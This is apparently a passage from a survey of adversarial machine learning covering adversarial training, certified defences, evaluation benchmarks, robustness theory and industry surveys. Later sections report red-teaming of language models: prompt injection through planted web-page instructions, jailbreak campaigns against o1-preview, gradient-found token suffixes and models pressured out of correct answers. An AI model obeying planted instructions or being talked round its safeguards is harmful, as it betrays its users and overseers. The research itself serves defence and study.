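A search like this could miss much more damaging changes elsewhere in the allowed range. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The searches ended at many altered images that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They concluded that a network trained against PGD should resist any attack that relies only on gradients. This conjecture rests on experiments, which don't rule out a rare, much more damaging change that none of the searches found.

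Mądry and colleagues' best networks classified over 89% of MNIST images and 46% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. The figures were over 95% and 64% for attacks transferred from other networks. Larger networks did better, because a boundary that leaves a margin around every training image is more complicated than one that only separates the classes. The researchers published their code and invited others to attack the networks.

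Adversarial training requires much more computation than ordinary training. Each attack step needs a gradient calculation, so training with seven steps per batch takes eight calculations instead of one. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues noted that adversarial training had proved difficult on a dataset as large as ImageNet, and that training against small changes to every pixel gives only limited protection when the limit on the attacker's changes is measured differently.

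How well adversarial training works also depends on the strength of the attack used during training. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training reached only 30% accuracy under the new attack, less than adversarial training alone. ME-Net reached 32%, while the same network design reaches at least 40% with adversarial training alone. In both cases the added defence had weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

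### Certified defences

A network that withstands many attacks may still fail against a better one. Certified defences avoid this problem by proving that no change to the image within a stated size limit can alter the network's answer. The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) put in its standard form.

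Any classifier can be run on many noisy copies of an image x, with the most common class taken as the answer. Each copy is made by adding random noise to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the most common class comes up with probability p, which is more than one half, how far can an attacker move the image before another class might win?

Let δ be the attacker's change and r = ‖δ‖₂ its size. In the worst case, only the component of the noise along δ matters, and this component is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The base classifier most favourable to the attacker is correct when the component is below some threshold and incorrect when it is above. For the correct class to have probability p, the threshold must be σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable is below with probability p.

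Adding δ to the image shifts the component by r, so the probability of the correct class falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

This is still more than one half as long as the expression in brackets is positive. The answer therefore cannot change for any r smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. If the base classifier is less consistent under noise, so that p is only 0.6, R falls to about 0.13.

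The proof holds for any base classifier, including a deep network of any design. Smoothing works because the designer can calculate how much an attacker can change the vote. Randomness alone is not enough, as the broken random defences had shown.

In practice the designer estimates p from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit, so the guarantee holds with high probability, for example 99.9%. At that confidence level, the radius is only about 3.8σ even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer. More noise (a larger σ) allows a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. The classifier also has to run thousands of times to certify one answer.

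The guaranteed distances are also small. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 image, a change of that size is about a third of a grey level per number. An attacker who may change every number by 4/255 can move the image a distance of about 6, so a certificate at 0.5 gives no guarantee against the attacks that researchers usually try.

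### Evaluation rules, AutoAttack and RobustBench

In 2019 Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published guidelines for testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The group included people known for breaking defences and people who had built them, such as Mądry. They ask designers to state a precise threat model, attack their own defence adaptively, report accuracy with and without an attack, and publish the code and trained network. They also recommend checks that reveal a failing attack, several of which Athalye and colleagues had listed the year before:

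- An attack with many steps should succeed more often than one with a single step.
- A white-box attack should succeed more often than a black-box one.
- A larger budget should lead to more successes, and an unlimited budget should lead to success on every image.
- Random guessing within the budget should not find adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.

Thermometer encoding had failed the second check in its designers' own tests. Their white-box attack reduced its accuracy to 80%, while images altered to fool another network reduced its accuracy to 67%.

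Researchers disagree about whether a defence is more robust if attacking it takes more effort. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* counts a defence as stronger if attacks on it need more steps, but Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds per image instead of one.

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, so Croce and Hein developed a standard test, AutoAttack, in 2020. It runs four attacks, including two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and one attack that uses only queries to the model. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran the test on more than 50 published models. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

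RobustBench uses AutoAttack to compare models, but AutoAttack can miss weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues report that AutoAttack had been tried on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and that it only partly succeeded against two that they broke completely. They add that for any fixed attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. RobustBench therefore restricts the kinds of defence it accepts, excluding, for instance, those that use randomness when classifying.

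The table lists selected networks, with AutoAttack results rounded to whole numbers. Most of the figures come from RobustBench. The budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

| Year | Data | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 95% | 0% |
| 2017 | CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87% | 44% |
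| 2019 | CIFAR-10 | The same idea, with 500,000 extra unlabelled images | 90% | 60% |
| 2020 | CIFAR-10 | Larger network and extra images | 91% | 66% |
| 2023 | CIFAR-10 | Millions of computer-generated images | 93% | 71% |
| 2024 | CIFAR-10 | Larger network and more generated images | 94% | 74% |
| Baseline | ImageNet | Ordinary training | 77% | 0% |
| 2020 | ImageNet | Adversarial training | 68% | 38% |
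| 2023 | ImageNet | Adversarial training of a newer, larger network | 79% | 60% |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 30 percentage points in seven years. The networks behind this rise all use some form of adversarial training, and most of the later progress came from larger networks and more data. The 2017 network had a robust accuracy of 46% when its designers tested it, and three years of better attacks lowered that by only about two points.

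### What the gap says about security

The 2024 network classifies 94% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack and 74% under attack. An attacker can therefore make it misclassify about a fifth of the images it normally gets right, using changes people would barely notice.

Spammers and fraudsters often need only one success, so 74% accuracy on attacked images gives less protection than it appears to when they can choose among several images. If the network's failures on different images were independent, it would misclassify at least one of five attacked images 78% of the time.

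The figure is also a poor guide to attacks outside the budget. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign changes a few areas a great deal, and the network in the table learned to resist only small changes across the image. A high score on RobustBench is therefore no evidence that a camera system is safe. Real attackers also rarely have the network's weights and may not be able to control every pixel, so a system with a low score may still be hard to attack in practice.

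When an attack changes what an image shows, a network that keeps its original answer is making a mistake, so 100% accuracy under attack is not always the right target. Tramèr and colleagues discuss a defence for MNIST with a claimed accuracy of over 75% against an attacker who could change 55 pixels. Earlier research had found that changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a digit differently.

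### Language models as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool could fully evaluate every defence, and that people would have to design adaptive attacks by hand. *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark by Carlini, Rando and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, tests whether a language model can design such attacks. The model receives a published defence and its code, and has to write an attack that breaks it.

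At best, language models broke 87% of the defences written as exercises for students and 37% of the real ones from research papers. Exercise code is short and readable, while research code can be long and hard to run, so breaking a real defence takes more than knowing how to attack that kind of defence. Still, 37% is a substantial share of work that used to require specialists, and language models have improved since. A model's successful attack shows that a defence is broken just as a person's would, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that the defence is secure, because a person or a better model may still break it.

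## Why accurate networks were not robust

After seven years of progress in adversarial training, the best network in the CIFAR-10 table above still misclassifies a quarter of attacked images. One explanation is that robustness is harder to learn than accuracy, so defences would have lagged however hard researchers worked on them. From 2018, theorists tried to work out why a network that does well on ordinary inputs might be easy to attack, and what it would take to make it robust.

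### Accuracy from fragile features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple classification task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input has a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other features are weak, and each is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a small mean whose sign matches the label's.

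Suppose there are 100 weak features with a mean of 0.3. Each has the correct sign about 62% of the time. Their average also has a mean of 0.3, but its standard deviation is only 1/√100, or 0.1. The average has the wrong sign only when it falls at least three standard deviations below its mean, so a classifier that uses it is right about 99.9% of the time, more often than one that uses only the strong feature.

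Now an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.6. Shifting each weak feature against the label moves the mean of their average from 0.3 to −0.3, and the classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.6 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

Combining the two kinds of feature does not solve the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the strong feature is right with probability p, any classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

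δ · p/(1 − p)

For p = 0.95, this bound is 19δ. A classifier with 99% accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% accuracy at most 76%.

The limit arises because attacked inputs look like ordinary inputs with a misleading strong feature. In ordinary data, when the strong and weak features disagree, the strong one is nearly always wrong, so an accurate classifier has to follow the weak ones. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong on at most 1% of inputs. The strong feature is misleading in 5% of inputs, so the classifier can follow it in at most a fifth of those cases. Under attack, the classifier follows the strong feature equally rarely, although that feature is right in 95% of cases, so its accuracy is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

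More training data does not help, because the conflict lies in the data distribution. Ordinary training also favours the fragile solution, since it uses any feature that helps predict the label. Tsipras and colleagues saw something similar in linear classifiers of MNIST digits, where ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label. Leaving those pixels out made the classifier more robust but less accurate.

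### Learning from features that people can't see

To find out whether real networks rely on fragile features, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, first defined them. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if

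average over (x, y) of [ min over allowed changes δ of y·f(x + δ) ]

is also above zero. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. In the example above, the strong feature's average is 0.9 without an attack and 0.3 with one, while the average for a weak feature falls from 0.3 to −0.3.

Ilyas and colleagues then built a training set in which only non-robust features pointed to the labels:

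1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick a class at random, such as "cat".
2. Change the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the result "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on it, and test that network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

Almost all the labels in this training set look wrong to a person. If adversarial changes were meaningless noise, the new network should score about 10% on CIFAR-10, the result of random guessing among its ten classes. It scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a normally trained network. On a simplified version of ImageNet, it scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6%.

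The adversarial changes might also have slightly altered visible features, which would have helped the network. A second version of the experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. In that version, all images of a class got the same wrong label; for example, every dog was labeled "cat". A network that relied on visible features would learn to call dogs cats and do badly on the test, but the new network still classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

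In the opposite experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was much more robust than one trained the same way on the original images. The weakness therefore comes partly from the data, since the same training method gives a more robust network when the fragile features are removed.

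The results may also explain transfer without relying on the linearity argument. Two networks trained for the same task are likely to learn the same fragile features, so a change that exploits those features fools both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled images. Adversarial examples transferred most often to the designs that learned the most from these images.

Not all adversarial examples work this way. Ilyas and colleagues mention some by Nakkiran that don't transfer and from which another network can't learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights. Researchers also disagree about what non-robust features are. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), many may respond to small parts of things people do see, such as a cat's whiskers.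 *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are really useful, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. Neither objection changes the main result that networks can learn to recognise ordinary images from changes that people barely notice.

### Objections to the trade-off

If networks get part of their accuracy from fragile features, making them robust should reduce their accuracy somewhat. This does not imply that every accurate classifier must be fragile. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attacker in Tsipras and colleagues' model does not produce proper adversarial examples.

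The numbers in the example make this objection plausible. After the attack, the weak features average −0.3, which is about 66 million times more likely for the other class than for the original. The strong feature favours the original class by only 19 to 1. Someone who knew the data distribution perfectly, but didn't know there had been an attack, would also choose the other class. The example differs in this way from a photo of a dog with a faint pattern added, which people still see as a dog.

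*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured how far apart images of different classes are in standard datasets, and concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is "not intrinsic". If every image is more than 2ε away from every image of another class, and an attacker can move an image by at most ε, the altered image remains closer to its original than to any image of another class. A classifier that could look up the nearest original image would be right every time, with or without an attack. But this only proves that such a classifier exists, and a designer has to find one from a limited training set. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task where perfect accuracy and perfect robustness are both possible, but ordinary training finds an accurate classifier that is not robust.

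Results on CIFAR-10 also suggest that the trade-off is not fixed. The ordinary accuracy of the best adversarially trained networks rose from 87% in 2017 to 94% in 2024, and their robust accuracy rose too. Some trade-off remains, since the best ordinary networks now have close to 100% accuracy on this dataset.

### The extra data that robustness needs

Networks may need more training data to be robust than to be accurate. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for two classes whose features follow normal distributions with opposite means.

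In an invented example, each input has 10,000 features. Each feature has a standard deviation of 5 and a mean of 1 or −1, and the sign of the mean is reversed in the other class. A designer with only one labelled example can use its feature values as the weights of a linear classifier. New inputs from the same class as that example have an average score of 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the score is almost always above zero and the classifier is almost always right.

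But the weights are mostly noise, and their average size is about 4.1. An attacker who changes every feature by 0.5 lowers the score by 0.5 × 4.1 × 10,000, or about 20,000, and the classifier fails. If the designer averages 25 examples instead, much of the noise cancels and the average size falls to about 1.2. The same attack lowers the score by only about 6,000, so the classifier is still right.

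Schmidt and colleagues proved a general version of this. With d features and a suitable amount of noise, one example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy, but the number n needed for robustness satisfies

c · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ · ε²√d

where c and c′ are constants. For a fixed ε, four times as many features require roughly twice as many examples. The lower limit applies to every learning method, however much computing power it uses.

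The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends heavily on the kind of data. If every feature is either −1 or 1, the designer can round each input to the nearer value, which undoes any change smaller than 1. One example is then enough for robustness as well. MNIST comes close to this case, and a rounding step did make MNIST networks robust with much less data, but it made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10. Success on MNIST was therefore a poor guide to other images, although designers had tested many early defences mainly on it. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of later work, also describes the amount of extra data as dependent on the distribution.

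In Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, an adversarially trained network classified almost all attacked training images correctly, but only 47% of attacked test images. Its ordinary test accuracy was about 87%, so it was mainly its robustness that failed to generalise. On a collection of more than 600,000 photos of house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. Later gains on CIFAR-10 from extra images, real and generated, fit well with the explanation that robustness requires more data.

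### How far more computing power can go

The 2024 network in the CIFAR-10 table came from an attempt to measure how robustness grows with scale. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They then fitted a formula to the networks' losses:

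loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and E the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Bartoldson and colleagues also let B and E depend on the quality of the generated images. The fitted formula helped them choose better combinations of network size and data. One of their networks was more robust than the previous record holder, with less than a third of its size and the same computing power for training.

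Their largest network reached 73.71% robust accuracy. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off at about 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect generated images. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the best network needed. Those calculations would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the specialised processors of 2024. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, and a better training method could change the prediction.

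People also make mistakes on this test. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked images that the network had got wrong. On average they got about 64% right, 25 percentage points less than on the same images before the attack. If they got all the other attacked images right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%. That assumption is generous, and three colleagues are a very small sample. The attack also targeted the network, so the figure does not show how people would do against an attack designed to fool them.

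Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In some of these, the attack had made the object look like something else, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the human estimate is 96.46%. Including invalid images therefore understates the network's robustness, but the gap between the network and people stays at about 17 percentage points without them.

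### Larger language models

By 2019, becoming more capable had not made image classifiers robust. In guidelines for testing defences published that year, Carlini and colleagues called robustness "orthogonal to performance", because an attacker could reduce a network's accuracy from better than human to no better than random guessing.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). They trained the models to classify texts, then used gradients to find ten tokens (words or pieces of words) that would change a model's answer when added to the end of a text. To separate robustness from skill, they counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

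Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. When Pythia models classified film reviews as positive or negative, the attack worked almost every time on the smallest model and less than 20% of the time on the largest. For spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the task was comparing the lengths of two words. Larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack, but these versions had already received safety training.

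Adversarial training improved robustness much more reliably than increasing model size did. On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing power to reach the same robustness. When both sides doubled their computing power, the attacker gained at every model size tested, though less against larger models. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually have the advantage if this trend continues. But no model reliably resisted the attack when the added tokens came at the start of the text instead of the end, so robustness to one attack did not always carry over to a slightly different one.

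More recent results are also mixed. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three reward models, which score the quality of a language model's answers, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. Attacks that inserted sentences worked better on the larger models, but the 3-billion-weight model was generally the most robust across attacks. *FLUKE* (2025) tested three Llama 3.1 models on ordinary rewordings of maths problems rather than attacks. The problem rate (lower is better) for spelling changes was 10% with 8 billion weights and 2% with both 70 billion and 405 billion. For negation, it fell only from 22% to 17%, then rose to 18%.

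Models with similar accuracy can also differ greatly in how easily a user can talk them out of a correct answer. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), SmolLM3-3B and Llama 4 Maverick both started with about 68% accuracy. A wrong suggestion overturned every correct answer from SmolLM3-3B. It scored zero for robustness to pressure, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 58.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 95.3% accuracy and scored 81.7% for robustness, so a model can do well on both. The study tested social pressure, and a search for the most damaging input might give different results.

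### More time to reason

Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, and a designer can let them use more computing power for these steps. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether the extra computing power makes the models harder to attack. They used OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training for the tasks.

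In one test, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted it to answer 42, for example, or to add 1 to the correct answer. In another test, the model answered questions using a web page in which the attacker had planted instructions. In most of these tests, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

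Forty people also tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. Zaremba and colleagues then tested the successful prompts on the other levels.

| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
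| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

More reasoning made the attackers work about twice as hard, but they still succeeded. It also did little against an automated attacker that rephrased harmful requests and needed only a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear rules, since a request rephrased to sound innocent may no longer break them. Attackers can also try to make the model reason less, and one prompt designed to do this worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

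Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning can make smaller open models more robust too. But when the attacker could see the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Companies can hide these steps, though Wu and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to extract them, or reach them through the tools a model uses.

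According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for example because of adversarial training. The paper proposes that this is because a model can apply its instructions to attacked inputs only if those inputs resemble its training data closely enough. If that is right, reasoning adds to robust training but can't replace it. The evidence comes from models older or smaller than the leading ones of 2026, which may behave differently.

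### Slow defence and earlier neglect

The difficulty of robust learning is a good explanation for slow progress on defences after 2014. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed adversarial training that year, but much of the later improvement depended on data and computing power that researchers did not yet have. The difficulty does not explain why so many other defences failed as soon as someone tested them properly, because their designers could have run better attacks without first solving robust learning.

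The difficulty of making networks robust also doesn't explain why researchers neglected the security of deep networks before 2013. It could have discouraged only researchers who knew about it, and the theory of why robustness is hard came about five years after the first well-known attack. Attacking a network was also much easier than defending one, and researchers could have run the fast gradient sign method in the 1990s on the networks that read handwritten digits.

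## Real attackers, companies and rules, 2016 to 2026

Defending a network against tiny changes to its input is hard, and some researchers doubted that success would improve security much. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most papers on defences studied an abstract game with no clear connection to any real threat. Goodfellow, whose earlier work had helped to make this game popular, was a co-author.

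Gilmer and colleagues looked at more than fifty papers and found that the rules for the attacker hardly varied. The attacker receives a random image, may change it by up to ε, and wins if the model misclassifies it. The researchers instead asked what attackers can submit in practice, and looked for a realistic example of each case.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed too little for anyone to notice | None found |
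| A given input, changed in any way that preserves its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Any input that does not look suspicious to people | A disguise that gets a banned person past both a face recognition system and the guards |
| Any input that contains what the attacker wants to deliver | Spam or malware |
| Any input at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

In the boxing example, a pirate streams a pay-per-view match to people who haven't paid for it. An automated system compares streams with the original and shuts down copies, so the pirate has to alter the video. The viewers know the stream is illegal and only want to follow the fight, so the pirate can crop the picture, put a large border around it or film a television screen, as real pirates do. Making the changes imperceptible would be harder and wouldn't help the pirate.

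Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case in which an attacker needs an imperceptible change. A subtle change can help, for example by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't make one work can try a larger change.

They also considered examples that were common in papers on defences. Eykholt and colleagues had needed considerable skill to design stickers that made a network misread a stop sign, but someone who wants to cause a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it over without knowing any machine learning. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Cheque fraud, another example, already works without fooling a network, and a bank may reverse a payment sooner if the amount doesn't match the image of the cheque. So fraudsters may have had less reason than one might expect to attack the digit-reading networks of the 1990s.

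Gilmer and colleagues exempted much of the older research on spam, malware and network intrusions from this criticism because that research had started from real attackers.

### Small changes as a minimal test

A natural reply is that small changes are a minimal test. An attacker who may make large changes may also make small ones. If S is the set of small changes and T is a larger set that includes them, then

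robust accuracy against T ≤ robust accuracy against S

so a model that fails the easy test must also fail the harder one. This is correct, and it gives researchers a reason to study small changes even if no criminal would limit themselves to them.

But a model that passes the easy test may still fail the harder one. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken with changes of at most 0.3 per pixel. They changed the background without limit, leaving only the digit and the pixels close to it untouched. The digits were still readable, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well. This typically took six attempts and required no knowledge of the network.

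The reply also assumes that both attackers know the same amount about the model. The boxing pirate can change far more of the video than the attacker in a typical paper, but doesn't have the detector's weights. A detector that fails the minimal test against an attacker with full knowledge might still stop most pirates.

Gilmer and colleagues wrote that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended small changes to inputs as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and had hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems. By 2018 that did not seem to be happening.

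Such a defence can even help an attacker who submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. In the CIFAR-10 table above, the network with ordinary training classifies 95% of unaltered images correctly, and the adversarially trained network from 2017 classifies 87% correctly. If the attacker submits ten random images, the chance of at least one mistake is about 40% for the first network and 75% for the second.

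Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point and said so in the paper. He thought the total number of errors mattered less than how easily an attacker could find and repeat them. The fast gradient sign method, for example, leads to an error almost every time on an undefended network. He suggested that designers should estimate how often they will face an attack. If a share q of inputs comes from attackers, a is the ordinary accuracy and r the robust accuracy, the overall accuracy is

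(1 − q)a + qr

By this measure, the 2017 network is better than the undefended one only if attackers send more than about 15% of the inputs. For the 2024 network in the same table, the threshold is about 1.3%. Adversarial training therefore became worthwhile for many more systems, provided the attacks are of the kind the network was trained to resist.

### What attackers did instead

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do. The team included researchers from universities and from companies such as Meta and Norton. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues trace the project to another Dagstuhl seminar, in July 2022, where several participants from industry remarked that "real attackers guess".

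Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning."

They then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate the websites of banks and other companies to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. In July 2022 it sent them 9,174 pages that involved the 40 most frequently imitated websites. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The others were unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

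The 100 pages used simple tricks, sometimes several at once, and showed no sign that the phishers had calculated gradients. The phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped the logo or other parts of the page on 20, and left out the company's name on 16. Many of these tricks stop software from reading text in images, and phishers have used them for decades.

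However, the sample includes only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A good gradient attack would make the detector classify a phishing page as harmless with high confidence, so the page would never have reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out gradients even for the pages they saw, because a lucky guess can look the same as a calculated change. Their answer in the slides to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)". The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones.

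Facebook's defence against spam shows why methods from research papers may be hard to use. Someone who posts a forbidden image has to get past four layers:

1. The first looks for automated activity, such as a program that sends many requests in a short time.
2. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
3. The third looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting much faster than ordinary users do.
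4. Only the last examines the content, often with a deep network of the kind that researchers attack.

An attack that needs thousands of queries would probably fail at the first layer. Spammers usually don't learn which layer blocked them, and Facebook may respond differently to the same post at different times. A surrogate model of the image classifier would help only against the last layer.

The number of queries is also a poor measure of the effort or money an attack takes. In a 2021 competition, teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector. The winning pair needed 320 queries, compared with 608 for third place and 9,982 for fourth. But the pair submitted their last solution after 42 days, while the third-placed contestant, working alone, finished on day 12. The 42 days overstate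 the pair's effort, because they waited to see how others did. Still, they had replaced queries with expert knowledge, which can cost a criminal more than computing time.

In an online discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote that calculating an adversarial attack takes few resources compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern. He also asked why his company should give priority to adversarial examples when its detectors already missed many attacks that were more common.

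Researchers, by contrast, mostly studied deep networks and images. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at 1,549 papers from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found 88 on attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 78 considered only deep networks and 63% used images, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusions. One in five tested a real system. Only 24 were about defences, though the proportion might be different at machine learning conferences, where researchers published many of the defences described earlier.

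By then, researchers no longer neglected deep networks, but they did neglect the systems around the networks and the simple tricks that people used against them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a 2026 paper on network intrusion detectors, still calls gradient attacks on these detectors impractical, because outsiders can't see the gradients and the features of network traffic constrain one another. It cites earlier research that found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a detector.

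### What companies knew

In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft reported interviews with 28 organisations. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare. At each organisation, they spoke to the person responsible for building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same.

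All 28 organizations said that the security of AI systems was important to their business. But only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about securing their own models, 22 said they lacked the right tools. One security analyst, who was more worried about fraudulent emails and malware, said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". Many analysts also assumed that popular software for building models, such as TensorFlow, already protected against attacks.

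The interviewers showed each organisation a list of attacks and asked which one would affect it most.

| Attack | Votes |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Reconstructing private training data (model inversion) | 4 |
| Backdoors | 4 |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Adversarial examples made from physical objects | 0 |

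The votes add up to 29 although each organisation had only one, so at least one figure must be slightly wrong. The order is still striking, because adversarial examples had received by far the most attention from researchers. Kumar and colleagues suggest that physical examples got no votes partly because none of the organisations made cars or drones. The sample also included many security companies and no startups, so it probably overstates how much ordinary companies knew.

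For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues used an anonymous questionnaire to reach more people. They recruited 139 practitioners, most of them in Europe and the United States, through their own contacts and online communities. They asked participants whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI system, and asked the 24 (17.3%) who said yes what had happened.

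Only five of the 24 answers described an attack on the learning itself. Three reported evasion, but two of these were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the participants doubted anyone had caused on purpose. The third involved job seekers who sent many applications to find out what worked. Two reported poisoning. One gave few details, and the other described workers at a partner company who had to label training data and delayed or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them. Of the remaining answers, six described data breaches, four ordinary attacks such as the theft of computing power, and nine were too vague to classify.

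About half of the participants thought an attack on their AI system in the next 12 months was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17.2% thought it was likely or very likely. Those who considered poisoning or evasion irrelevant most often explained that outsiders had no access to the data. This can be a good reason, but the sabotage came from people with authorized access.

Participants who knew more about adversarial machine learning were more concerned about individual attacks, so some of the others may have been unconcerned because they didn't know the risks. Only 28.7% reported any knowledge of the subject. To check how carefully people answered, Grosse and colleagues invented an attack in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. Participants rated it less relevant than the real attacks, although some were very concerned about it.

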